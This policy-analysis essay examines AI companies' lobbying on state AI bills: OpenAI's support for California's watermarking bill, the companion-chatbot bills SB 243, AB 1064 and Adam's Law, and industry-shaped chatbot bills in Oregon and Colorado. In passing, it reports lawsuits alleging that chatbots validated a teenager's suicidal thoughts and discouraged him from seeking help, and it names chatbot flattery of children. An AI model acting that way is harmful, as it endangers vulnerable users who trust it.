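OpenAI and Adobe were absent from the Judiciary Committee's list of supporters in June, but both appear on the Senate's list of 25 August. So do Digimarc and Steg.AI, which sell watermarking technology and could expect new customers if the bill passed. Microsoft is not on the Senate's list, but Jackson (2024) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California's AI Watermarking Bill* that TechCrunch had seen a letter of support from the company.

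On 26 August, the trade associations TechNet (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, the CCIA and NetChoice thanked Wicks for the amendments but told her they still opposed the bill. They said platforms could not reliably detect and label video and audio made with other companies' tools, and that only a few cameras could attach provenance data. They also worried that people would start to ignore labels if they saw them everywhere. Their main complaint about the duties on developers was that the test reports could help attackers if the state failed to keep them secret.

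Most of these objections reflected the concerns of platforms and device makers. OpenAI made no cameras and ran no large social network, so unlike Google and Meta, it would have avoided the duties the associations disliked most. OpenAI may therefore have had a competitive reason to support the bill. That reason fits Microsoft less well, because Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the search engine Bing and would probably have had platform duties.

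### Comparing OpenAI's two letters

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote both letters. In the one supporting AB 3211, he said that new technology and standards could help people understand where content came from and avoid confusing human work with realistic AI content. Tong reported that he also said transparency about AI content was especially important in an election year.

Kwon's letter against SB 1047 was mostly about which level of government should regulate AI. Senator Scott Wiener replied that it "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). His reply was largely fair, because Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the bill's required safety protocols but did not say that the protocols themselves would be harmful or impossible to write.

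An argument about which level of government should regulate AI can apply to any state AI law, including one on labelling. The table lists the main arguments in OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 and shows whether each would also count against AB 3211.

| Argument against SB 1047 | Does it count against AB 3211? |
|---|---|
| A patchwork of state laws would slow innovation | Yes. TechNet asked for a federal standard on labels for much the same reason. |
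| Federal agencies have the technical expertise | Mostly. President Biden had told the Commerce Department, which Kwon named as one of the expert agencies, to study standards for watermarks and labels. |
| States would compete with the federal government for scarce experts | Yes. California's Department of Technology expected to need 14 new positions and to struggle to match private salaries. |
| Congress is already considering legislation | Partly. Two senators had proposed a federal AI Labeling Act in 2023. |
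| Chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security | No. AB 3211 did not address them. |
| Companies and engineers might leave California | Only weakly. The final duties on developers were light, and moving away would not have exempted a system that Californians could use. |

Kwon's letter against SB 1047 accepted "targeted AI policies" from states, so OpenAI was not contradicting itself when it supported AB 3211. It is less clear that AB 3211 was targeted, because even after the amendments it regulated image generators, cameras, social networks, messaging services and search engines. Kwon also ended his letter by saying that the federal government primarily regulates the telephone and the internet, and that AI "needs to be regulated in the same way".

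OpenAI's strongest argument against SB 1047 was therefore national security, because that argument did not also apply to AB 3211. Its objection to a patchwork of state laws applied to both bills. OpenAI could still have believed that labelling justified differing state rules and SB 1047 did not, but Kwon would then have needed to explain what was wrong with SB 1047's safety duties. A year later, in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI said it had "consistently argued" that consistent federal guidelines were the best approach, though its support for AB 3211 was at least a partial exception.

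### The labelling law California enacted instead

AB 3211 never reached the governor. The Assembly had passed the strict version without a single vote against it, and the Senate Appropriations Committee approved the bill by 4 votes to 2 on 15 August. On 31 August, the last day of the session, Senator Gonzalez had it moved to the inactive file, and the version that OpenAI supported died without a floor vote. The bill's official history does not include a reason for the move.

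Newsom did sign another labelling bill, SB 942, on 19 September, ten days before he vetoed SB 1047. Senator Josh Becker wrote the bill, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024). According to the Judiciary Committee's June summary, it would require businesses that provide generative AI to offer detection tools and put both visible and invisible marks on AI content. The summary mentions no duties for camera makers or social networks, whose burdens TechNet had stressed in its last letter on AB 3211.

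SB 942 was aimed at developers like OpenAI, so OpenAI had little reason to want the law if it supported AB 3211 mainly because that bill burdened platforms. If OpenAI wanted AI content to carry labels, it had good reason to support both bills. Any private advice it gave Newsom on SB 942 would therefore help show why it supported AB 3211.

### How well each motive fits

OpenAI supported labelling before it supported AB 3211. In July 2023, it and six other companies promised the White House they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and visual content and tools to recognise it. OpenAI later joined the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, and announced it would attach the coalition's metadata to images made with ChatGPT and its DALL-E 3 model. If OpenAI believed in labels, it might well have wanted a law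 that made its competitors use them too.

The same history also meant that AB 3211 would have added little to OpenAI's compliance costs. The bill's two main duties for developers, marking content and offering a detection tool, closely matched the White House promise. The European Union's AI Act was also going to require developers to mark AI content in a machine-readable way. AB 3211 might still have added some costs because it required provenance data that was hard to remove, and people can strip metadata from a file or take a screenshot without it. But these costs would have been small compared with those of an annual audit or a delayed model release.

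The November 2024 election was a weaker reason to support AB 3211 than it seemed, because the bill's duties would not have started until July 2026. The bill could have helped in later elections, but in 2024 the election mainly made support for labels good publicity.

OpenAI may also have been concerned about its reputation, because it had just publicly opposed a safety bill. Supporting AB 3211 let the company show that it didn't oppose all regulation. Yet OpenAI does not seem to have been embarrassed about opposing SB 1047, since it emailed its opposition letter to a news outlet itself, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*.

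OpenAI backed the weaker bill just as the stronger one approached a final vote, so its support may have been a strategic concession. A simpler explanation is that both bills had to pass by 31 August, so any company that wanted to influence either had to speak by then. The amendments of 22 and 23 August may also have given OpenAI a reason to support AB 3211 that it lacked in June.

It is also unclear how supporting AB 3211 would have hurt SB 1047. The two bills were before different chambers. The Senate had passed SB 1047 in May and was considering AB 3211, while the Assembly had passed AB 3211 and was considering SB 1047. The concession would have made more sense if both bills had reached Newsom, who could then have signed one and vetoed the other. OpenAI may have hoped for that outcome in August, and because supporting AB 3211 required little of the company, even a small chance of it could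 have justified the support.

The bill's low cost to OpenAI and the company's existing commitment to labels are enough to explain its support, judging from this case alone. The support may have been a strategic concession, but the public record can be explained without assuming so. The evidence that it was sincere is somewhat stronger because OpenAI had already acted on labels, though the company risked little by supporting the bill.

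The date of Kwon's letter to Wicks could change this assessment. If he wrote it before 22 August, OpenAI was endorsing a bill that still included text watermarks, chatbot consent and independent audits, which would be much stronger evidence of sincere agreement. A request from OpenAI that Wicks keep an expensive duty would also be much stronger evidence. Evidence for a strategic concession would have to connect the two bills, such as internal emails that discussed AB 3211 as a way to defeat SB 1047, or testimony from a legislator who saw labels as a substitute for safety rules.

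## California's competing chatbot bills, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's support for AB 3211 is hard to link to the fight over SB 1047 because AB 3211 dealt with labels and SB 1047 with catastrophes. California's next pair of AI bills offers a better test because both addressed the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. (A companion chatbot sustains a social or emotional relationship with its user.) The legislature passed both bills in September 2025. SB 243, by State Senator Steve Padilla, relied on warnings and safety procedures. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably harm them. Two trade associations that had opposed both bills came to support SB 243 while still fighting AB 1064.

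The two bills addressed the same problem, so passing the weaker one could reduce demand for the stronger one. Modest voluntary programmes had a similar effect in experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz.

### Precautions or a guarantee

The table compares SB 243 as enacted with AB 1064 as the legislature sent it to Governor Newsom. The details of SB 243 come from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), and those of AB 1064 come from the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), except for the penalty, which comes from Newsday.

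| Subject | SB 243 (signed) | AB 1064 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship; exempts customer service, workplace tools, video game characters and standalone voice devices | Those that simulate a humanlike relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue; exempts customer service, research help and internal business tools |
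| Who counts as a minor | Users the company knows are under 18 | The same until 2027, then everyone the company has not reasonably determined to be an adult |
| Disclosure | Tell users they are talking to AI if they might think otherwise; remind minors every three hours and suggest a break | None in the final list of duties |
| Self-harm | Keep and publish a protocol for preventing such content, with referrals to crisis services | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage it |
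| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and against urging minors into sexual conduct | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably have erotic or explicit exchanges with them |
| Therapy and flattery | No specific rule | No access for minors if the chatbot could foreseeably offer unsupervised therapy, or put agreeing with a child above accuracy or safety |
| Enforcement | Injured people may sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | The attorney general could seek $25,000 per violation |

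Compliance with SB 243 depends mainly on a company's precautions, while compliance with AB 1064 would have depended on what its chatbot could do. Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations with teenagers a day and gives a forbidden answer in one of every million. A company that has tested the chatbot, added filters and set up crisis referrals could reasonably claim to comply with SB 243, even though it would know to expect about two forbidden answers a day. Under AB 1064, it would have had to exclude minors or persuade a court that such rare failures didn't make the chatbot "foreseeably capable" of giving forbidden answers.

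Opponents of AB 1064 based their argument on this difference. A coalition led by the CCIA told legislators that general-purpose models could comply only by excluding everyone under 18. It gave the example of advice on healthy eating, which is useful to most teenagers but might encourage an eating disorder that a user has not mentioned. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, argued that almost any AI tool would fit the bill's definition of a companion.

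Supporters of AB 1064 wanted a broad definition. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill was meant to cover general-purpose chatbots that simulate relationships, including the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine had used. A law limited to products sold as artificial friends would not have covered Raine's case, which did the most to get the bill passed. The disagreement was therefore partly about whether a teenager is better off with an imperfect general-purpose chatbot or with none, and a person could sincerely oppose the bill on that ground.

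Bauer-Kahan had already made concessions. The Senate removed several provisions and applications that had drawn opposition, leaving only the behaviours it considered most harmful. The trade associations still opposed the narrower bill, which suggests they objected to the bar itself, not just to loose drafting.

### What SB 243 lost and who changed sides

SB 243 had passed the Senate 28 to 5, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025). Its supporters began withdrawing their support in September, when new amendments cut back its protections. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, obtained withdrawal letters from the Tech Oversight Project, Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics.

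The Tech Oversight Project objected to the amendments because they removed audits by outside firms, delayed some of the requirements, and added what the group called "industry-friendly exemptions" for products such as video games and smart speakers. The paediatricians wrote that without outside audits and the other lost protections, the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture". They feared that parents would wrongly think their children were protected, and that other states would copy the law.

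As these groups left, the CCIA and the Chamber of Progress moved towards supporting the bill. Kovacevich called it "practical, targeted, and workable". Aodhan Downey of the CCIA found it more reasonable and tailored than AB 1064. He said AB 1064's "subjective" standards would invite lawsuits. TechNet and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI startups led by Andreessen Horowitz and the startup investor Y Combinator, still opposed both bills.

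A trade association might back a bill it had opposed to make a more expensive one less likely to pass. Suppose SB 243 would cost the association's members $1 million a year and AB 1064 would cost them $20 million, mostly in lost teenage users. If the association's support made SB 243 20 percentage points more likely to become law, the members' expected costs would rise by $200,000 a year. Making AB 1064 one percentage point less likely to become law would offset that increase. The amendments to SB 243 lowered its cost, so an even smaller reduction would be enough.

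An association that objected to audits and broad definitions could also have switched because it sincerely preferred a bill without them. Industry pressure was not the only source of the amendments. Newsom's office had been consulting on them, according to *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025), and Padilla wanted rules that could take effect in January. He and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both. The bills became alternatives mainly because some lobbyists, and eventually the governor, treated them that way.

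Large AI companies had ties to associations on both sides of SB 243. Google, Apple and Amazon help fund the Chamber of Progress, which backed the bill, while Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to TechNet, which opposed it.

### The lobbying and Newsom's decision

In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying the California legislature. The CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. The four industry groups spent about five times as much as the two advocacy groups. All these sums include lobbying on other bills and leave out the summer, when lobbying on the chatbot bills probably peaked.

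Advertising is easier to connect with particular bills. Lima-Strong searched Meta's library of political advertisements and found that TechNet had spent roughly $10,000 on more than a dozen ads against AB 1064, the stronger bill. The American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 ads about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, with claims that it would "hurt classrooms", and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. These are small sums for such large industries.

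Newsom signed SB 243 and, on 13 October 2025, vetoed AB 1064. In his veto message, he called the behaviour AB 1064 addressed "abhorrent" but feared the bill's restrictions might amount to a ban on minors using these products. He said teenagers had to learn to use AI safely. He also pointed to SB 243 as his response to dangerous chatbot conversations and promised to work with legislators on another bill the next year.

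This is good evidence that SB 243 served as a substitute for AB 1064, at least in the governor's public reasoning. It doesn't show that he would have signed AB 1064 if SB 243 had failed, because he would still have worried about a ban. TechNet thanked him for the veto, while Common Sense Media's chief executive, Jim Steyer, blamed "the tech lobby".

The day after the veto, OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. In a statement headed *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025), Bauer-Kahan accused the company of putting use of its product ahead of safety. She had just lost her bill, and the announcement concerned adults, so her accusation is weak evidence about what OpenAI wanted for children. But it made the company's record on child safety a bigger public issue shortly before OpenAI proposed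 its own chatbot law.

### Two ballot measures become one

Californians can pass laws by popular vote if a measure's sponsors collect enough signatures. Soon after the veto, Common Sense Media proposed a ballot measure with similar restrictions, the California Kids AI Safety Act. In December 2025, OpenAI filed a rival measure that mostly repeated SB 243, including its suicide protocol and its reminders every three hours.

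Each measure contained a clause under which, if both passed, only the one with more votes would take effect, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). If 55% of voters had approved Common Sense Media's measure and 58% had approved OpenAI's, the stricter Common Sense rules would have failed despite majority support. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative. The filing is the clearest case of strategic concession in the dispute, because OpenAI's measure would have added almost nothing to the cost of complying with existing law and could have blocked a much more expensive measure.

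OpenAI gave up that advantage on 9 January 2026, when it and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which Common Sense Media (2026) wrote. OpenAI accepted provisions that its December proposal had lacked: independent audits reported to the attorney general, age estimation, limits on advertising and the sale of children's data, and rules against simulated romance and emotional dependency.

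As part of the compromise, Common Sense Media dropped a ban on smartphones in schools and a rule that would have kept minors from using any chatbot capable of erotic or sexually explicit talk. Like AB 1064, the rule depended on what a chatbot could do, regardless of how hard the company had tried to prevent it. The compromise kept many of AB 1064's aims but dropped this standard, the bill's most demanding.

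CalMatters reported that the measure needed 546,651 signatures and described it as an amendment to the state constitution, but that figure is the requirement for an ordinary statute. In California, a statute requires signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and a constitutional amendment requires 8%, so an amendment would have needed about 874,600.

The sponsors halted the ballot measure before it reached voters. A coalition of child-safety advocates, civil society groups and technology policy organisations had criticised the measure and the way OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed it, and wanted the legislature to write the rules. Padilla welcomed the compromise as a breakthrough but also thought the matter belonged with lawmakers and the governor. Business groups agreed because a ballot measure gave them no part in the drafting.

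### Adam's Law in the legislature

Padilla introduced SB 1119 on 17 February 2026, and the Senate passed it 39 to 0 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026). Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks were its other authors. The bill built on the terms of the abandoned ballot measure, which OpenAI had accepted in January.

The trade associations now used SB 243 as an argument against going further. In an April 2026 letter, *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots*, the California Chamber of Commerce and four other associations opposed SB 1119 unless it was amended. One of them was the CCIA, which had backed SB 243 as the better alternative the year before. The associations asked legislators to learn from SB 243 first and said it would not take effect until July 2027, which is actually when companies must begin their annual reports to the state under that law.

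The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the CCIA also opposed another bill that would have tightened SB 243's rules on sexual content, calling it premature, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A group that supported SB 243 to prevent stricter rules would oppose such a bill. A group that thought SB 243 was about right would too, but it would have had less reason to object to a modest change in its wording.

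In the April letter, the associations also said that auditors had no expertise in how a product affects children's emotions, and that companies had spent millions of dollars on audits under European law. They called the liability rules "excessively punitive" because each missed notice would count as a separate violation and prosecutors could seek punitive damages even if nobody had been harmed.

Several later amendments addressed such complaints. The table compares the 25 June text with the final law. It is based on the committee's analysis, the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) and the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026).

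| Provision | Text of 25 June 2026 | Law signed on 10 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year, once the attorney general has adopted regulations | First by January 2029, or before a later launch; then every two years and before changes that increase the risk to children |
| Audit reports | All go to the attorney general, who may share them with researchers | Companies send a summary and publish a shorter one; the attorney general may request a full report for cause |
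| Public penalties | $5,000 per child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones, plus punitive damages | The same amounts; punitive damages no longer among the listed remedies |
| Lawsuits by families | For actual harm from any violation, with punitive damages | For actual harm from violations of certain duties; financial harm must exceed $1,000 and emotional harm must be serious |
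| Risk of self-harm | Notify a linked parent within 12 hours | If the threat is credible and imminent, notify a linked parent or connect the child to a crisis line |
| Memory of past chats | Off unless a parent consents, with deletion within 48 hours | Off by default, but companies may offer it to users aged 16 or over if they have effective safeguards |

Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032 from submitting and publishing audit summaries. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The final text is weaker because a company can meet this duty by connecting the child to a crisis line. The company must try to notify a parent if it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because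 of conversations with the chatbot.

Some provisions became stricter over the summer. The final law requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The committee's summary of the June text did not list these measures. By default, both versions limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day.

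Adam's Law differs from AB 1064 mainly in the phrase "reasonable measures". It covers most of the behaviour AB 1064 listed, but allows a company that has taken adequate precautions to offer teenagers an imperfect chatbot. This answered Newsom's objection to AB 1064 and gave companies that wanted teenage users a reason to prefer the new bill.

### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's partial exemption

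OpenAI's letter to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119 (Padilla, Wicks, Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), is dated Friday 28 August, the day the Assembly made its last amendments to the bill. The company did not announce its support until 31 August, shortly before the bill passed. O'Leary, its vice president for global policy, praised the bill's independent audits, age checks and limits on advertising.

Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* relays a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak to Newsom about the bill the week before. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly. The last amendments narrowed families' right to sue, but nobody has shown that Altman requested or influenced that change. If he did, OpenAI would appear to have supported the law in exchange for less liability.

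OpenAI's position on memory is better documented. Its letter called memory "integral" to a safe experience for teenagers and praised legislators for trying to preserve responsible uses of it. The June text would have required companies to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent consented, while the final law restricts companies less when users are older teenagers. OpenAI gave educational reasons for caring about the provision, but it also had a commercial one, because memory makes a chatbot more useful and harder to leave.

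The exemption that Anthropic negotiated, according to Forlini, is only partial. A company that bars minors avoids the risk assessments, parental controls and crisis rules for children. It must still either determine users' ages or give every user the main protections designed for children, and it must publish a description of how it complies. The exemption applies to any company that excludes minors, not just Anthropic, though Anthropic benefits from it immediately.

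The exemption frees Anthropic, a direct competitor, from most of the law's duties, which makes it harder to explain OpenAI's support as an attempt to raise its rivals' costs, as in Kennard's model. OpenAI may still gain an advantage over companies that want teenage users but have fewer safeguards.

### Why a cheap concession is not enough

Adam's Law is the hardest case for the view that companies endorse narrow harm bills because the bills have little effect on them. OpenAI wants teenagers to use ChatGPT, so the law's main duties, including audits and default limits on children's usage time, apply to it in full. If a negligent violation affected 10,000 children, prosecutors could seek $50 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

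That same month, OpenAI was also asking California to strengthen SB 53, so it is unclear which frontier law it could have hoped to avoid. A company trying to use a child-safety law to distract legislators from frontier rules would probably not have asked for stronger ones.

OpenAI's existing safeguards weaken this evidence. On 18 August it had launched ChatGPT for Teens, with parental controls and protections that apply automatically to users it believes are under 18. Its model rules already prohibited romance with teenagers and claims of sentience. Much of the law therefore covered what OpenAI was already doing, although it made those practices compulsory and added penalties. The endorsement also came too late to have much effect in the legislature, but it could have mattered more to Newsom, who had vetoed AB 1064.

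OpenAI's agreement with Common Sense Media is more informative than its August letter, because OpenAI accepted audits and age checks before anyone had introduced SB 1119. But it was facing a stricter ballot measure at the time. It could have fought that measure, much as Uber, DoorDash and other companies spent $200 million in 2020 on a successful ballot measure to protect their business model. The compromise may have been a larger kind of strategic concession, with OpenAI accepting substantial duties to avoid losing its teenage users altogether. OpenAI may also have come to believe in those duties, or wanted to avoid a campaign against children's advocates.

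Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths make these motives harder to separate. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from seeking his family's help. The plaintiff in Garcia v. Character Technologies alleges that a companion chatbot contributed to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy in Florida. Such cases gave OpenAI both evidence of a serious harm and a strong reason to be seen acting on it. Opposing a law named after Adam would have brought bad publicity to a company his parents were suing. At the signing, his mother said the law would help save lives, and OpenAI and Pinterest publicly supported it the same day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026).

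The timing suggests that the Raine lawsuit alone did not persuade OpenAI to accept stronger rules. Four months after the Raines sued, OpenAI was still proposing a ballot measure that mostly repeated SB 243. It agreed to audits only in January, when it faced both the lawsuit and a competing measure from an organisation it would have had to campaign against.

Families were already suing chatbot companies without the law, so giving them a right to recover damages for actual harm adds less to OpenAI's exposure than it would for a company that nobody could otherwise sue. But the law also requires companies to document the risks they find, and in their April letter the business groups warned that such assessments could become "fodder for litigation". If a plaintiff can obtain those documents, they may show that a company knew about a danger before a child was hurt. Supporting the law therefore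 carries a real legal risk for OpenAI, which is already facing the Raines in court.

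## Company-drafted chatbot bills in other states

California's chatbot laws came out of fairly open bargaining, with public letters and a published ballot measure. A company can shape a law earlier by supplying the draft. In early 2026, Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* counted 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. Many state legislators work part-time with few staff, so a finished draft on a subject that worries voters saves them a lot of work.

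A lobbyist offers the bill's text to a legislator willing to sponsor it. A local nonprofit then speaks for the bill, since a children's charity is usually more persuasive than a technology company. If the bill does well, the lobbyist can take the same text to the next state. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project said in Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* that technology lobbyists were using this "well-documented playbook" on chatbot bills, and that proxy groups made the bills appear to have local support.

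Google has worked through another group before. In 2025 it emailed small-business owners a petition against AB 566, a California bill on browser privacy settings. CalMatters' *Google launched behind-the-scenes campaign against California privacy legislation; it passed anyway* (2025) found that the petition was in the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which Google funds, and that the bill's author did not know about the emails. The author later added liability protections for browser companies but would not say who had asked for them. This is evidence that Google uses intermediaries, but not that it drafts laws, since it was trying to stop this bill.

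Offering legislators a template is not improper in itself. Advocates for stricter rules have one too, the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026) from the privacy group EPIC. The bill's supporters include local groups in Oregon, Georgia and Texas. But EPIC published its template openly, so a legislator who receives it knows where it came from.

A company also has an ordinary reason to want the same text in every state. Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that differences between state laws could push companies to follow the strictest one nationwide.

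### Oregon's law and six similar bills

Oregon enacted SB 1546 on 31 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law builds on California's SB 243, but *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) places it in a "next generation" of laws that also deal with how chatbots keep users engaged. Companies must tell users that they are talking to AI and have a protocol for preventing suicide. They must also stop chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors, according to MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation*. Individuals can sue for statutory damages (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026).

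In March, Transformer compared Oregon's law with bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six had a similar structure to Oregon's law but contained wording that favoured companies. Oregon's law is a useful baseline, though not necessarily the source of the other bills. Colorado's bill dates from 19 February, before Oregon's passed, so the two may share an earlier template.

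All of the six bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service. Because this exemption depends on where a chatbot is offered, a company could offer the same chatbot as a regulated app and as an unregulated feature of its email service. There is a good reason to exempt chatbots based on their function, such as customer service, since a law written for companion chatbots should not make a shop's returns assistant file reports on suicide prevention. MultiState found that even Oregon and Washington had trouble separating companions from customer-service tools.

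An exemption based on where a chatbot appears also helps some firms more than others. Duo, the invented company with both a video platform and an AI model, could put its chatbot inside the platform, but Solo has no platform to use. Google and Meta resemble Duo, while OpenAI and Anthropic are closer to Solo.

The bills also limited who could sue a company, and the most restrictive left enforcement entirely to the attorney general. Businesses have long argued that allowing private lawsuits encourages frivolous claims. Jai Jaisimha, a co-founder of the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, replied that attorneys general often lack the staff and money to enforce such laws themselves.

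The third difference was in which minors the bills protected. Hawaii's bill required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's extra protections applied only to "an account holder who is a minor", so children who used a chatbot without an account would get none of them. Jaisimha called such wording a "technical loophole", although SB 243 also protects only users the company knows are minors.

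The Chamber of Progress, whose members include Google and OpenAI, objected to the age rules for the opposite reason, arguing that Hawaii's wording could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data on users' behaviour. Koustubh Bagchi, one of its vice presidents, said there was "no way to verify a user is a minor without being privacy invasive". The objection has some merit, because a company cannot easily tell how much evidence makes it "reasonably certain" and may collect more to be safe. But requiring companies to know less about their users would leave more children unprotected, so legislators cannot fully satisfy both sides.

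### How Colorado's exclusions changed

Colorado's bill shows how much a legislature can change a company-drafted bill. *House Bill 26-1263*, as introduced, had six exclusions, a $1,000 penalty per violation, and a clause protecting AI developers whose models other companies turned into chatbots.

The House removed that clause and the exclusion for embedded chatbots. Its 20 April version, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), also required companies to estimate users' ages and raised the penalty to $5,000 for each unlawful output. But the House also added six exclusions, bringing the total to eleven. On 5 May, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* restored the exclusion for embedded chatbots in a narrower form.

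| Excluded product or use | Main condition on 5 May | In the February bill? |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for developers or researchers | Primarily designed and marketed for them | Yes |
| Shopping, payment and customer service | Primarily designed for such tasks | No |
| Chatbots on one narrow topic | Cannot produce sexually explicit content or maintain talk of suicide or self-harm | Yes, without this condition |
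| Business tools | Designed and marketed for listed purposes such as productivity or training | Yes, for any commercial use by businesses |
| Assistants on consumer devices | Cannot produce sexually explicit content or encourage talk of suicide or self-harm | Yes, without this condition |
| Internal business use | Used solely for internal purposes | Yes |
| Video game features | Talk only about the game | No |
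| Theme park features | Talk only about the park | No |
| Services for organisations under the federal health privacy law | Used by such an organisation or its contractor | No |
| Providers under Colorado's medical malpractice law | Used by such a provider | No |
| Educational tools | Limited school purposes; not designed to simulate companionship | No |
| Features inside other software | Not designed to simulate companionship; not a conversational AI service or part of a social media platform | Yes, without the companionship and social media conditions |

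The Senate adopted four more amendments on 8 May, so the wording of the enacted exclusions may differ in places.

Colorado's list of exclusions is so long partly because its basic definition is very broad. It starts with any publicly available AI system that "primarily simulates human conversation", which could describe a bank's help desk, while SB 243 starts with chatbots that can meet a user's social needs. The more products a definition covers by accident, the more exclusions it needs, and each exclusion gives lobbyists another clause to influence.

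### Which chatbots the Colorado law covers

The law seems to cover the standalone ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude apps, and Character.AI, which is built around conversations with invented characters. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT primarily writes and analyses rather than "simulates" conversation, though it does both by conversing. The law doesn't exempt companies that bar minors, so Anthropic would still have to estimate its users' ages.

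Transformer suggested that the exemptions for embedded chatbots could let companies such as Meta and Google avoid the rules. The February wording of Colorado's bill left this unclear. It excluded a feature within another program "that is not a conversational artificial intelligence service", and those words could describe either the feature or the program. Because Instagram is not a chatbot, the exclusion would have covered Meta's chatbot inside it if the words described the program, but not if they described the feature.

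The Senate's amendment makes an exemption much less likely for Meta and for Grok on X, since features of social media platforms no longer qualify. It is less clear whether Gemini inside Gmail is exempt. Gemini there is not designed as a companion, but if it counts as a conversational AI service, it fails one of the exclusion's conditions. But on that reading, the exclusion covers only features that the law would not have reached anyway, and courts usually try to give each clause some effect. Google therefore has a better chance than Meta of benefiting from the amendment. Senator Iman Jodeh, one of the bill's sponsors, moved the amendment, and the committee's record does not identify any company as its source.

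Colorado's exemption for voice assistants excludes any that can generate sexually explicit content, however rarely. A speaker that follows fixed commands would easily qualify for the exemption, but one that runs on a large language model might not. California's vetoed AB 1064 used the same kind of test to decide which chatbots minors could use.

### The meaning of "technically feasible"

The February bill required "reasonable measures" to prevent sexually explicit conversations with minors. The House changed this to "technically feasible measures". The enacted law applies the same standard to statements that simulate emotional dependence, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026).

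Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide after using a chatbot, asked Governor Jared Polis to veto the bill. She said the standard deferred too much to companies, according to Murray (2026), in *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*. Healthier Colorado, a nonprofit that supported the bill, reads the standard the opposite way. In *Governor Polis Signs Bill to Protect Users from Harms of Conversational AI* (2026), it says that all that matters is whether a system is capable of something, regardless of the cost.

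Suppose one filter stops 99% of explicit replies and costs $1 million a year, while another stops 99.9% and costs $20 million. Under a "reasonable measures" standard, a company could argue that the first was enough. On Healthier Colorado's reading, it would have to buy the second, which would make the law stricter than California's Adam's Law on this point. Montoya fears that the company would say the second filter could not work with its product, and that the state would lack the expertise to disagree. Both readings are untested, because the House text did not define the phrase and the duties don't begin until 1 January 2027.

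Healthier Colorado also says that each violation now carries a $20,000 penalty, four times the House figure, though the official summary gives no amount. At either amount, deterrence depends on the attorney general bringing cases, and Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 26-1263* (2026) shows no new money or staff for that work.

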